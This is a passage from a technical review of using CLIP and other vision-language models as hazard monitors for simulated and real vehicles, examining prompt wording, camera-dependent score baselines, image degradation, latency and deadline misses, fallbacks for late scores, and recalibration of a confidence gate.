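VLMs can also fail to flag danger. Qu and colleagues' model gave high safety scores to some simulated collisions. Lowering the alarm threshold might catch some of these cases, but it would also cause more false alarms. These studies used different models, prompts and images, so their error rates do not apply to CLIP on a particular car. They do show that a model's plausible description of a scene is weak evidence that it will sound an alarm at the right time.

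### Lead time on other roads and cameras

Tetteh and Fleming did not measure lead time on MetaDrive, even though its Hard setting is the only place where their method detectably reduced catastrophes. They could run the same test there by recording CLIP's scores before each collision and comparing them with scores from uneventful driving. If the danger score rose before collisions on Hard but not on Easy, part of the June explanation would become plausible again. If it rose on neither, the improvement on Hard would need another explanation.

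They did not test a real camera either, and Richards used separate still images, which cannot show whether a score rises in time. A proper test would need video leading up to collisions and near misses, with the moment of contact or closest approach marked, and ordinary driving recorded by the same camera. It should also test prediction more than 1.6 seconds ahead. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking about 2 seconds before it would otherwise reach a stationary obstacle, and any delay in the model adds to that. Dashcam recordings could provide such video without staged crashes, although an alarm threshold that works for one camera may not suit another.

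## How prompts and camera views shift the score

Prompt shift is a change in the prompt score when the danger stays the same. Tetteh and Fleming left it as an open problem in June. The term covers three changes, and each needs its own test.

| Change | On a car | On a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for the same scene | An engineer replaces "the car is about to crash into another vehicle" with "the car is in an unsafe situation" | "About to drop the object" becomes "losing its grip on the object" |
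| The same wording with new images | The camera moves from the windscreen to the roof, or night falls | A camera on the wrist replaces one above the table |
| A new instruction from a user | A passenger asks the car to pull onto the pavement to unload | A worker asks the arm to tip a box of screws into a tray |

Tetteh and Fleming suggest "about to drop the object" as a danger prompt for robot arms, but an arm that tips out screws on request could match it well. A car that mounts the pavement to unload, as its passenger asked, likewise matches a sentence from their traffic list, "the car is drifting onto the sidewalk or off the road".

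CLIP's arithmetic shows where each change comes in. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity is just a dot product, and the margin is

margin = v · w

Here v is the image vector, and w is the average vector of the safe sentences minus that of the dangerous ones. Rewording the sentences changes w, while a change of camera or weather changes v. A user's instruction changes neither, but it changes which frames should raise an alarm.

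Some systems also include the user's instruction in the prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' test car, GPT-4 received the passenger's spoken request, so two passengers who wanted the same thing could get different answers if they phrased it differently.

### A baseline unrelated to danger

The same arithmetic explains why the score has a baseline. If v̄ is the average image vector from one camera, the margin for any frame splits into two parts:

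margin = v̄ · w + (v − v̄) · w

The baseline is v̄ · w, which is the same for every frame from that camera. It depends on the viewpoint, lighting, the simulator's rendering style and the wording of the prompts. Only the rest of the score can change with what happens in a particular frame.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the margin in 200 frames from each of 12 test videos, one for each level of the racing simulator and three for each MetaDrive setting. The table also shows the confidence gate at its default setting, |2σ(100 × margin) − 1|, where σ is the sigmoid function.

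| Setting | Median margin | Median gate |
|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne-L0, no barriers | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| FormulaOne-L1, 200 barriers | 0.018 | 0.72 |
| FormulaOne-L2, 200 barriers, more of them near the goals | 0.025 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive, nine videos | 0.026 to 0.046 | 0.86 to 0.98 |

The June paper gives a narrower range for MetaDrive, about 0.034 to 0.046. The September paper lists the nine videos separately, and three of them fall below that range.

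All 2,400 frames fit the safe prompts better than the danger prompts, by a margin of at least 0.004. An alarm set at the obvious cut-off of zero would therefore never have gone off in these videos. Richards also used zero as the cut-off in his test on road photographs, so the number of hazards he counted depends partly on how well his prompts happen to fit ordinary roads.

An alarm with a fixed threshold above zero goes off at different rates in different environments. In a separate sample of 25,000 frames from FormulaOne-L2, the median margin was 0.0144 when the car was incurring a collision cost and 0.0195 when it was not. An alarm that went off below 0.0144 would catch half of the frames with a collision cost. The same alarm would go off in more than half of all frames on L0, which has no barriers to hit, but in fewer than half of the frames in every MetaDrive video.

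The gate has the same problem. At a typical margin, it removes half of the CLIP bonus for safe-looking driving on the empty track but almost none of it in MetaDrive traffic, so the driver on the empty track gets the smaller bonus.

A higher margin means that the frames look safer. Tetteh and Fleming argued in June that the margin is a meaningful signal because it rises with the difficulty of the racing track, but such a signal would rank the most crowded track as the safest. The ranking also changes in the larger sample, where the median for frames without contact was 0.0225 on L1 and 0.0195 on L2. Each original median came from one video of one policy, which is too little to separate the effect of the track from that of the driving.

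The MetaDrive Easy videos suggest that how the car drives has a large effect on the score. All three videos use the same prompts, camera view and traffic density, but each shows a different trained policy. Their median scores were 0.046, 0.046 and 0.026. The 0.020 difference is about four times the gap between contact frames and other frames on L2. A threshold could therefore stop working after a software update that changed only how the car drives.

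The images and the prompts both differ between the two simulators, and Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot tell from their figures how much of the gap comes from each. Scoring the traffic frames with the racing prompts, and the racing frames with the traffic prompts, would help separate the two effects.

### Training with other prompts

Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with three sets of prompts to test the effect of wording. The main set, v1, has four sentences describing safe situations and four describing dangerous ones. In the September paper, v2 has one general sentence of each kind, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation". The third set, v3, has two specific sentences of each kind, such as "the car is about to collide with another vehicle in front of it". The table shows the catastrophe rates in MetaDrive.

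| Prompts used in training | Hard, 10 training runs | Easy, 3 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (no CLIP) | 31.6% | 14.0% |
| v1, four sentences of each kind | 19.4% | 32.7% |
| v2, one general sentence of each kind | 22.2% | 26.0% |
| v3, two specific sentences of each kind | 20.4% | 23.3% |

All three prompt sets reduced catastrophes on Hard and increased them on Easy. In Bullet Safety-Gym, the rates with CLIP were between 11.7% and 14.0%, compared with 13.8% without it. Tetteh and Fleming calculated no confidence intervals for these comparisons. The sets also differ in the number of sentences, so the test does not isolate the effect of wording.

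Much of the difference between the sets is probably due to chance. In the three training runs on Hard that used the same seeds as Easy, v1 cut the catastrophe rate by 18.7 percentage points, v2 by 5.3 and v3 by 7.3. Over all ten runs, the cuts were 12.2, 9.4 and 11.2 points, so the gap between the best and worst sets shrank from 13.4 points to 2.8. The 9.4-point gap on Easy could also shrink with more runs. The accidental repeat of the v1 training gave 25.2% on Easy, between the results for v2 and v3.

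On Hard, one vague sentence about safety worked about as well as four detailed ones. That would be reassuring only if the policies were using the content of the score. The bonus on Hard is nearly constant, so it could produce the same result whatever the sentences said. Training with irrelevant sentences, for example about fruit, would be a useful control. If those policies did equally well, the test would not show how CLIP copes with new wording.

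Tetteh and Fleming described the prompt sets differently in their June paper. There, v2 is the main set plus two danger sentences about stalling at low speed, and v3 replaces "barrier" with the more general "obstacle". They reported that catastrophe rates differed by at most 5 points between the sets and took this as a sign that the method does not depend on one phrasing. If the June description is correct, v3 changed only one word. The September prompt sets differ more in wording, and their results differ by more than 5 points on Easy.

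The two papers also describe the main prompts differently. In June, Tetteh and Fleming said they had used the racing prompts in MetaDrive and Bullet, changing only "racecar" to "car". In September, they listed separate prompts for each simulator. By the June account, CLIP compared images of a car about to hit another vehicle with the sentence "the car is about to crash into the barrier", while by the September account the sentence was about another vehicle.

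The June advice for using the method on a new machine is to replace the noun, for example with "robot arm" or "drone", and rewrite the verb to suit the new danger. If Tetteh and Fleming wrote a new list for each simulator, their results do not show that such a small edit is enough.

### Changing a prompt after training

Each of these policies trained with the prompts under test, so it could adapt to the scores those prompts produced. On a vehicle with an onboard monitor, someone could reword a prompt after engineers have set the alarm threshold, and nothing would adapt to the new scores.

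An engineer can test how wording affects a monitor without any training or extra driving, by taking a recorded drive, keeping the threshold fixed, and counting how many alarms appear or disappear with each new wording. Each new sentence adds only one dot product per frame, so trying hundreds of paraphrases takes little compute. The recording should include near misses, because a paraphrase that doesn't change the results on an uneventful drive might still suppress the alarm for a near miss.

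Prompts that contain a negation need care. One of the racing prompts for safe driving is "the car is driving efficiently without collisions", and a v3 prompt describes clear space "with no imminent collision". If CLIP gives more weight to "collision" than to "without" or "no", a crash will raise the safe score. Scoring the same crash frames with and without the negative phrase would show whether this happens. The robot policy π0 seemed to make a related mistake with "except".

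### Glare, fog and overconfident answers

Richards found that degrading a road photograph can change CLIP's hazard verdict. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five larger question-answering models on driving questions. Three are general models, and the other two, DriveFusionQA-4B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, were trained further for driving.

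The researchers made four altered versions of every image:

- Glare adds a bright spot at a random place.
- Fog adds an uneven white haze with an opacity between 40% and 80%.
- Motion blur smears the image sideways over 15 to 34 pixels.
- Lens occlusion strongly blurs two to four patches, as if there were dirt on the lens.

The clearest effects were on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about images from several car cameras in Boston and Singapore. The questions ask, for example, whether an object is present, how many objects there are and what they are doing. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged correct.

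| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

Glare was the most harmful degradation for all three general models, while lens occlusion was the most harmful for Alpamayo. Training on driving data did not reliably protect models against degraded images. Alpamayo had the best scores on clean images but lost between 2.6 and 6.4 points when the images were degraded. DriveFusionQA lost no points, but it had the lowest score on clean images.

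The models' confidence did not fall along with their accuracy. Mammen and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With glare, Qwen's accuracy fell from 42% to under 30%, and its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare. A car designed to ignore uncertain answers would therefore still accept most of the wrong ones.

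A separate uncertainty measure, which takes into account how much the answer depends on the image, was not a dependable substitute. For LLaVA, the chance that this measure ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one fell from 64.7% on clean images to 52.1% with glare, little better than random guessing.

On DrivingVQA, a set of questions from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 points under any of the four changes. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because knowledge of traffic rules can help a model answer such questions even when it processes the image poorly. According to Mammen and colleagues, DriveBench, an earlier benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, showed that driving VLMs rely considerably on language patterns when the image is poor. A hazard monitor needs answers based on the image, so an answer that stays the same in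 fog is not useful to it if the answer comes from elsewhere.

Mammen and colleagues measured answers to general driving questions, so their results do not show how often a model misses hazards. The image changes were also synthetic, and none reproduces night driving or a moved camera. For natural conditions, the researchers point to AWDB, a benchmark of winter driving, and ObsDriveBench, which covers fog, rain, snow and low light.

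A good test of camera position would record one drive with two cameras at once. Each pair of frames would show the same danger, so any consistent difference between their scores would come from the camera. The same approach works for a robot arm with one camera on the wrist and another above the table. The effect of darkness is harder to isolate because traffic changes at night, but researchers could stage the same manoeuvre on a closed track in daylight and after dark.

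### Averaging, learning and fixing the prompts

Averaging several prompts makes the score depend less on the wording of any one prompt. If the errors of four prompts were independent and equally large, their average would have half the error of a single prompt. But a change of camera can shift all four similarities in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shared error. Subtracting the average similarity to the danger prompts from the average similarity to the safe prompts removes only the part of the error that affects both groups equally.

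Averaging can also hide a warning. The four danger sentences for the racing simulator cover different problems, including driving in the wrong direction. If an approaching barrier raises the similarity of the crash sentence by 0.04 and leaves the other three unchanged, the average rises by only 0.01, which is less than the difference between the baselines on L0 and L2. Taking the highest similarity, as Richards did, preserves the full 0.04, but a single unreliable sentence can then trigger the alarm.

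Tetteh and Fleming tested one, two, four and eight prompts per group on FormulaOne-L2, with one training run for each. They chose four because the return rose from 42.1 with one prompt to 48.4 with four, but only to 48.9 with eight. That return is almost entirely the CLIP bonus, so the increase is not evidence that four prompts detect danger better than one.

An engineer could instead learn the prompts from data, which Tetteh and Fleming propose as an extension. The image encoder stays frozen, and training adjusts the sentences, or their vectors, to separate dangerous frames from safe ones, which means finding a better w in the formula. This could correct a badly chosen sentence, but it requires labelled examples of danger, which a frozen model otherwise doesn't need. Such examples are scarce even in simulation. Only 269 of the 25,000 frames sampled from L2 had a cost. Those frames also show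 contact that has already begun, so prompts fitted to them would pick out collisions rather than the moments before them.

Learned prompts may also fit the simulator too closely. For example, a w that separates drawn barriers from a drawn track may rely on colours that no real road has. Learned vectors also need not correspond to any readable sentence, so a safety reviewer could no longer check them by reading.

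Mammen and colleagues tested Visual Evidence Augmentation as a way to handle poor images. It uses a model's own attention to emphasise the relevant parts of an image, without retraining. On NuScenes-QA-mini images with glare, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 29.5% to about 34.9%, still well below the 42.1% on clean images. It lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 2.4 points with glare and by 4.0 points on clean images. The method also adds time to every answer, and an engineer would have to test it on the exact model and task.

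The simplest precaution is to treat the prompts as part of the tested configuration, together with the model version, the camera and its mounting, and the image processing. Changing any of these would then require repeating the tests. This takes little effort and prevents untested changes in wording. The tests also have to cover the conditions in which the machine will work, including fog and glare. The designer can either keep user instructions out of the prompt and accept some false alarms, or include them and test many phrasings of each request. Retraining on reworded instructions, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did, is not an option while the model stays frozen.

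Fixed prompts would also stop an operator from adding a danger sentence, for example about ladders on the road, without new tests. The restriction is reasonable because even a sensible addition changes every frame's score. Suppose the four existing danger sentences have an average similarity of 0.24 on an ordinary road, and the new one has a similarity of 0.22. The danger average falls to 0.236, so the margin rises by 0.004. On FormulaOne-L2, the difference between frames with and without contact was about 0.005.

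## Average speed and worst-case delay

Tetteh and Fleming timed CLIP at 7.11 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100 and 9.11 milliseconds on a V100, two data-centre processors. They averaged each figure over 500 passes, after 50 warm-up passes. In June, they wrote that these times left about 95% headroom in a control loop that runs 25 times a second.

Each step of the loop lasts 40 milliseconds, so a pass of 7.11 milliseconds leaves 82% of the step free and one of 9.11 milliseconds leaves 77%. Both are below the claimed 95%, which would require a pass of 2 milliseconds. The claim would be about right if CLIP scored only every fourth frame, because 7.11 milliseconds is 4.4% of the 160 milliseconds that four steps take, but the June paper reports that CLIP scored every frame.

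Even a 77% margin is plenty, but an average doesn't show how late the slowest scores arrive, and a vehicle's computer is much weaker than a data-centre processor.

### What the 7 milliseconds leave out

The timing covers only one pass through the image encoder and the comparison with eight stored prompt vectors. On a vehicle, the camera also has to capture and deliver the frame, and software has to resize it and move it to the graphics processor (GPU). Other programs running on the GPU can delay this work, and the GPU slows down if it overheats.

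In Tetteh and Fleming's training logs for FormulaOne-L2, collecting a million steps of driving took 18.2 hours without CLIP and 22.5 hours when CLIP scored every frame. The extra 4.3 hours come to about 15 milliseconds per step, roughly twice the time of a single CLIP pass. This is only a rough estimate because the runs used different GPUs on a shared cluster.

Other published timings leave out the same stages. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports a VLA that runs 32 times a second on a desktop GPU, but the measurement starts with the images already in the GPU's memory and excludes input preparation, transfer and communication.

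*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed the processing stages of 18 open vision-language-action models (VLAs) on two embedded computers, including NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, which is made for robots. On the Thor, preparing the input on the CPU took between 3 and 49 milliseconds, depending on the model. A faster GPU does not shorten this stage. When the researchers optimised GR00T N1.7, its total time fell from 119 to 46 milliseconds, but the share spent on input preparation rose from 12% to 39%. About a third of that preparation time went on waking idle CPU threads.

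### Latency on embedded computers

The table shows some of Xu and colleagues' results on the Thor, without optional optimisations. The researchers measured the 5th and 95th percentiles, which bound the middle 90% of calls, by giving each model the same input repeatedly. For the last column, they compared typical times across 24 different frames from one episode.

| Model | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Spread across 24 frames |
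|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 77 ms | 76 to 79 ms | 3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 93 ms | 73 to 102 ms | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 250 ms | 243 to 360 ms | 10% |
| π0.5 | 405 ms | 392 to 426 ms | 2% |
| π0-FAST | 989 ms | 985 to 993 ms | 38% |
| VLA-0 | 6,293 ms | 6,244 to 6,310 ms | 12% |

π0-FAST looks extremely steady when it processes the same input repeatedly, but its time varies by 38% across frames. It generates its actions one token at a time, and some scenes need more tokens than others. A VLM that writes out a description of a hazard has the same problem. CLIP does not, because it does the same amount of work for every image.

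Timings also depend heavily on software. The unoptimised π0.5 took 405 milliseconds on the Thor, while *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports 127 milliseconds on the same computer (and 310 on the older Jetson Orin). Xu and colleagues reduced the time to 44 milliseconds with specialised software and low-precision weights, although that version also had a lighter workload.

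Calculated speeds tend to be optimistic. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) uses an analytical model to estimate that π0 could run 19 times a second on the Thor, where slow memory limits even the vision encoder. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates a minimum latency of 340 milliseconds for its model on the Thor and 108 milliseconds on a desktop RTX 5090. The measured median on the RTX 5090 was 225 milliseconds, about twice the minimum.

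CLIP is much smaller than these models. Its 151 million weights take up about 300 megabytes at 16 bits each, which the Thor can read from memory in about 1.1 milliseconds. The closest measurement on embedded hardware comes from *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a model for drones whose vision encoder took 18.2 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin. If CLIP took as long, more than half of a 40-millisecond step would remain free. Its average speed is therefore probably good enough for a vehicle, at least if the other stages are also quick.

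### Why an average says nothing about the deadline

Suppose 495 of 500 passes take 6.6 milliseconds each and the other five take 57.6 milliseconds each. The average is 7.11 milliseconds, but five scores miss the 40-millisecond deadline. With a camera running at 25 frames a second, a score would be late every four seconds on average.

Engineers use several measures to describe such delays:

- The deadline-miss rate is the share of passes that finish too late.
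- A tail percentile describes the slow end of the distribution. For example, 99% of passes finish within the 99th-percentile time, but at 25 frames a second the remaining 1% amounts to 900 frames an hour.
- Worst-case execution time is the longest that a pass can take under any permitted conditions. The longest time in a test is only a lower limit on it, because a longer test might include a slower pass.

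Rare delays are hard to measure with short tests. Xu and colleagues timed at most 100 calls per model, too few to estimate a 99th percentile reliably. Even if all 500 of Tetteh and Fleming's passes had met the deadline, the true miss rate could have been as high as about 0.6%, which would mean about 540 late scores an hour.

In much longer tests, Que, Liu and Yao (2026, *FALCON*) timed ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, over 100,000 frames on several processors. On a Jetson Orin NX, the slowest pass took up to 4.4 times as long as the median, depending on the power setting and the run. On an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre GPU in a shared cluster, the slowest pass in the worst run took 23.6 times as long as the median. If the 18.2-millisecond encoder on the drone's computer took 4.4 times as long, it would need 80 milliseconds, or two control steps.

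Competing programs were one cause of delay. On an RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPU, the ratio rose from 1.07 to 2.13 when another program used the GPU at the same time. This matters on a vehicle because planning and tracking software may have more to do in heavy traffic, when a danger score is most useful.

The smallest ratio over 100,000 frames, 1.44, came from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. If an operation always takes the same number of clock cycles, its computing time has a true upper limit:

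time = number of cycles / clock rate

The arithmetic for one operation in Que and colleagues' system takes about 930,000 cycles, or 4.7 milliseconds at 200 million cycles a second. With the time to fetch data from memory included, the operation typically took 52.5 milliseconds, and up to 88.7 milliseconds when other programs saturated the memory.

Worst-case delay is harder to limit on GPUs. According to *DARIS* (2025), methods that predict worst-case time on GPUs often reduce throughput or give overly pessimistic estimates. Better scheduling can still reduce the number of late results. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran 11 chains of GPU tasks on a self-driving bus and cut the deadline-miss rate by 61% compared with an earlier scheduler. Some results were still late, so the vehicle needs a rule for handling them.

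### How old a score can get

A score that arrives on time still describes the past. Score age is the time since the camera took the image behind the score now in use, and it peaks just before the next score arrives:

oldest age = time between scored frames + time to produce a score

If CLIP scores every fourth frame at 25 frames a second, the scored frames are 160 milliseconds apart. If each pass takes 7 milliseconds, a score can be 167 milliseconds old before the software replaces it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 3.3 metres in that time.

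| Schedule | Oldest score | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on every frame | 47 ms | 0.9 m |
| CLIP on every fourth frame | 167 ms | 3.3 m |
| A VLM that starts once a second and answers in 0.485 s | 1.485 s | 29.7 m |
| A VLM that takes 1 s and starts again immediately | 2 s | 40 m |

The 0.485-second answer time is that of Runwal and colleagues' observer at full precision. Camera delay would add to every row.

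The oldest age is also the longest time a new hazard can be in view before any score reflects it, because the hazard may appear just after the camera takes a frame. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop. With the once-a-second VLM, it could travel that far before the first relevant answer arrives.

Tetteh and Fleming's simulations avoid part of this problem. In MetaDrive and Bullet, CLIP scored every fourth step and the software reused the result for the next three. The simulated car waits while CLIP computes, so the computation doesn't add to the score's age, but a real car would keep moving during that time.

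### Reusing the last score

The June paper proposes to keep using the last score when CLIP overruns. Suppose a lorry pulls out just after the camera takes a frame of an empty road. With CLIP scoring every fourth frame, the car normally relies on the empty-road score for up to 167 milliseconds. If the software discards the next score because it is late, the delay rises to as much as 327 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6.5 metres. After three overruns in a row, the delay can reach 647 milliseconds, and the car travels 12.9 metres.

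Accepting a late score when it arrives would be better, since it is still newer than the one it replaces. If a pass takes 60 milliseconds instead of 7, this reduces the maximum age of a score from 327 milliseconds to 220.

Reusing the last score causes few needless stops, because it can prolong an existing alarm but not create a new one. The risk is a missed warning, especially just after the scene changes, when the old score is most misleading. Reusing a score does little harm while the scene stays the same.

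Que and colleagues provide some evidence on this kind of fallback from a system that builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from camera images. If a new map is late, a watchdog program publishes the previous one, shifted to allow for the car's movement and marked as stale. In tests with a simplified workload of fixed size, all 300,000 frames had an output within 110.2 milliseconds, against a target of 100.

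The watchdog guarantees an output but not its quality. Using a map that was half a second old reduced the share of pedestrian-occupied space labelled correctly from 14.8% to 11.6%, and using one that was a second old reduced it to 8.1%. A pedestrian who first appears in the missed frame is absent from the old map.

Que and colleagues estimate that the fallback would reduce pedestrian detection by only about 0.003 percentage points on average, because it was needed in about one frame in 1,100. This assumes that delays are unrelated to what is happening on the road. If they are more common in heavy traffic, the average will understate the danger. The estimate is also less reassuring for CLIP, because software can't shift a single danger score to match the car's new position, as it can with a map.

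### Slowing down when the score is too old

A car can reuse a score for a short time and then slow down or stop. A simple age limit leaves enough room to brake within the distance that the last image showed to be clear:

age limit = (clear distance − v² / 2a) / v

Here v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration. With 50 metres of clear road, a speed of 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the limit is about 1.07 seconds. CLIP on every fourth frame could miss five scores in a row without reaching the limit. The once-a-second VLM would exceed it in normal operation, so the car could go no faster than about 18 metres per second (65 km/h). A real limit would have to be shorter to allow for delays in the camera and brakes, and for hazards that move into the clear space.

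Slowing down often gives the software enough time to recover. At 10 metres per second, for example, the same 50 metres allow for a score up to 4.3 seconds old.

The number of needless stops depends on how often scores are late and how many late scores in a row the car tolerates. Before Que and colleagues switched on the watchdog, their simplified workload missed its deadline in 0.070% of frames. At ten frames a second, a car that stopped after every miss would stop 25 times an hour. If misses were independent, a car that stopped only after three misses in a row would stop about once in 80,000 hours.

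But misses may come in clusters, and their rate can change. In one run that began right after other work on the same board, 0.671% of frames were late. At that rate, again assuming misses are independent, the car would stop about 240 times an hour if one miss triggered a stop, or about once every 90 hours if it took three in a row. The age limit should therefore allow several misses, and engineers should test it after long periods of continuous use.

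Some systems already use time limits. Chen and Chandra's robot discards the VLM's last answer after 1.8 seconds, and the Ford van in Madison brakes if its camera stops delivering frames. These examples show that the rule is practical, but they don't show how many needless stops it would cause in traffic.

### Using a cautious default score

The software could also replace a missing score with one that indicates danger. Tetteh and Fleming's training code instead starts each episode with a danger score of zero, which lasts for the first three steps when CLIP scores every fourth step. The lowest real score in their large FormulaOne-L2 sample was 0.594. This matters little in training, but an onboard monitor that restarted this way would briefly indicate less danger than any frame in that sample did.

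A cautious default treats every overrun as an alarm. If the car stops for each alarm, a miss rate of 0.070% again means 25 needless stops an hour at ten frames a second. The default is more practical if it only reduces speed or increases clearance. The closest evidence is that Chen and Chandra's robot took a 5.0% longer path with a permanently cautious setting. A default that applied only during overruns would lengthen the path less, but a car might have to brake suddenly each time it took effect.

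### Switching to a backup detector

A smaller backup detector could cover the gaps, for example by checking the distance to the nearest obstacle with radar. It would add needless stops only when it raised a false alarm during a gap. If the main score were missing in 0.070% of frames and the backup gave a false alarm in 1% of those, a car processing ten frames a second would make about one needless stop every four hours.

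The backup should run on its own processor, since a program that delays the VLM could also delay a second network on the same chip. The board that Que and colleagues used draws at most 6.6 watts while running a network, so power need not be an obstacle. But their full mapping system took about 1.3 seconds per frame on this board, and its pedestrian detection was poor even with fresh images. The tests support using such hardware for steady timing, but the system they tested is not ready to use as a backup.

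A simple backup also cannot replace the VLM's main advantage. Radar may detect a stationary lorry, but it cannot detect that a vehicle beside a clear lane is on fire.

Running several networks all the time is another option. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a proposal in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 to combine different networks by vote, which could catch errors made by one of them. But the vote has to wait for enough networks to finish, which can make a late answer more likely.

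### Letting the controller run without waiting

In an asynchronous design, a late VLM answer does not delay the steering and braking commands. *LiteVLA-H* separates action outputs from scene descriptions on a drone's computer. It produces a single action token in 50.65 milliseconds and generates written descriptions, which take 150 to 165 milliseconds, at a lower rate in the background.

This design causes no needless stops by itself, and it already works in robot and driving systems. But it does not make the scores newer. If the drone's computer produced its longest descriptions one after another, a description could be 330 milliseconds old before the next one replaced it. For longer delays, the controller still needs an age limit, a cautious default or a backup. If the controller shares a chip with the VLM, engineers also have to check that the VLM does not slow it down.

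The software should calculate an answer's age from the time the camera took the image. If it starts counting only when the answer arrives, as Chen and Chandra's robot does, a slow answer can be based on an image much older than the age limit.

If every score had a capture time attached, engineers could record the score's age at each control step during hours of driving, with all the vehicle's software running and the computer at its hottest. The longest recorded age would not be a guaranteed maximum, but it would be a much better basis for an age limit than the average of 500 passes on an A100.

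## What recalibration at each deployment can and cannot repair

A score that arrives in time can still be misleading if the vehicle's camera or surroundings have changed the baseline. In June, Tetteh and Fleming proposed handling this by recalibrating the component at each deployment, which changes its thresholds and scales but not the model.

If a new camera adds 0.014 to every margin, subtracting 0.014 repairs the damage completely. But if glare gives a clear road and a blocked road the same margin, no new threshold can separate them. Shifting or stretching a score doesn't change how it ranks frames, so its AUC stays the same. In the lead-time test, CLIP's danger score did not rise before collisions, and a new threshold would not have changed that.

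Engineers can recalibrate with unlabelled images, which show what is normal for a camera, or with labelled examples of danger, which are much harder to collect.

### Centring the gate without labels

Tetteh and Fleming's method for unlabelled images adjusts the confidence gate on the CLIP bonus:

gate = |2σ(s(m − c)) − 1|

Here m is the margin, c is the centre, s sets the steepness, and σ is the sigmoid function. The gate is 0 when m equals c and approaches 1 as m moves away from c in either direction. By default, c is 0 and s is 100.

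To calibrate the gate, a policy that acts at random first collects 500 frames. The median margin of those frames becomes c, and the steepness is

s = log((1 + κ*) / (1 − κ*)) / IQR

IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the margins. κ* is the gate value that the designer wants at a distance of one IQR from the centre, c. Tetteh and Fleming set κ* to 0.5, so the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.10. In June, they gave c as 0.020 and s as about 320 for FormulaOne-L2, which implies an IQR of about 0.0034. Frames with margins of 0.0166 and 0.0234, one IQR either side of c, then get a gate of 0.5.

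If an engineer took this gate to MetaDrive without recalibrating it, a frame with a margin of 0.034, typical of one Hard video, would give s(m − c) = 320 × 0.014 = 4.48 and a gate value of 0.98. The gate would be almost fully open, and more open than the uncalibrated default, which gives that frame about 0.93. When Tetteh and Fleming recalibrated the gate on frames from the same video, its median value fell to 0.26.

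The rule gives a median gate of about 0.27 even when the margins are random noise, because half of the values in any symmetric distribution lie within half an IQR of the median. The lower value therefore does not show that the gate now detects danger. Recalibration makes the gate vary from frame to frame, but that variation may be unrelated to danger.

A buffer of 500 frames may also be too small. Across five calibrated runs, Tetteh and Fleming recorded centres from 0.014 to 0.029 and steepness values from 109 to 562. With s fixed at 320, a frame with a margin of 0.0195 would get a gate of 0.71 at c = 0.014, 0.08 at c = 0.020, and 0.91 at c = 0.029. If the frames are consecutive, 500 of them cover only 20 seconds of driving, so the calibration may depend on where the car started.

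### The calibration experiment

Tetteh and Fleming compared the default and calibrated gates on FormulaOne-L2 in three pairs of training runs, each pair sharing a seed. Over the last ten epochs, the average cost was 29.4 with the default gate and 23.7 with the calibrated one. With calibration, cost fell by 5.5 in one pair and 15.8 in another, but rose by 4.3 in the third. A paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.43 and an exact test gives 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With only three pairs, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.125.

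Besides the gate, the runs also differed in how often CLIP scored frames. Tetteh and Fleming reported in September that it had scored every frame in the default runs but only every fourth frame in the calibrated ones, although they had written in June that all settings except the gate were identical.

Two sets of five training runs with the same calibrated settings also differed widely, with average costs of 22.5 and 17.9. That gap is nearly as large as the 5.7 between the two gates. Even a clear reduction in cost would be weak evidence of safer driving, because cars on this track often kept their cost low by hardly moving. In MetaDrive, where the default gate was almost fully open, the calibrated setting never took effect, so there is no comparison of the two gates there.

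### How the absolute value reverses the ranking

In June, Tetteh and Fleming based their case for calibration mainly on how well the gate identified frames in which the car was already touching a barrier or wall. The gate's AUC for these contact frames rose after calibration from 0.13 to 0.82 on L1 and from 0.34 to 0.78 on L2. They described the earlier values as near chance and explained that the default gate had been close to 1 on every frame, which made the frames indistinguishable.

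That explanation cannot be right. If the gate gave every frame the same value, every pair would be a tie, and ties count as half, so the AUC would be 0.5. An AUC of 0.13 means the contact frame had the lower gate value in about 87% of pairs. In September, Tetteh and Fleming acknowledged that the ranking was inverted. Contact frames had lower margins than other frames, and the default gate value falls as a positive margin falls.

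The table applies both gates to the median margins that they published.

| Level and type of frame | Median margin | Default gate at that margin | Calibrated gate at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, contact | 0.0115 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| L1, no contact | 0.0225 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
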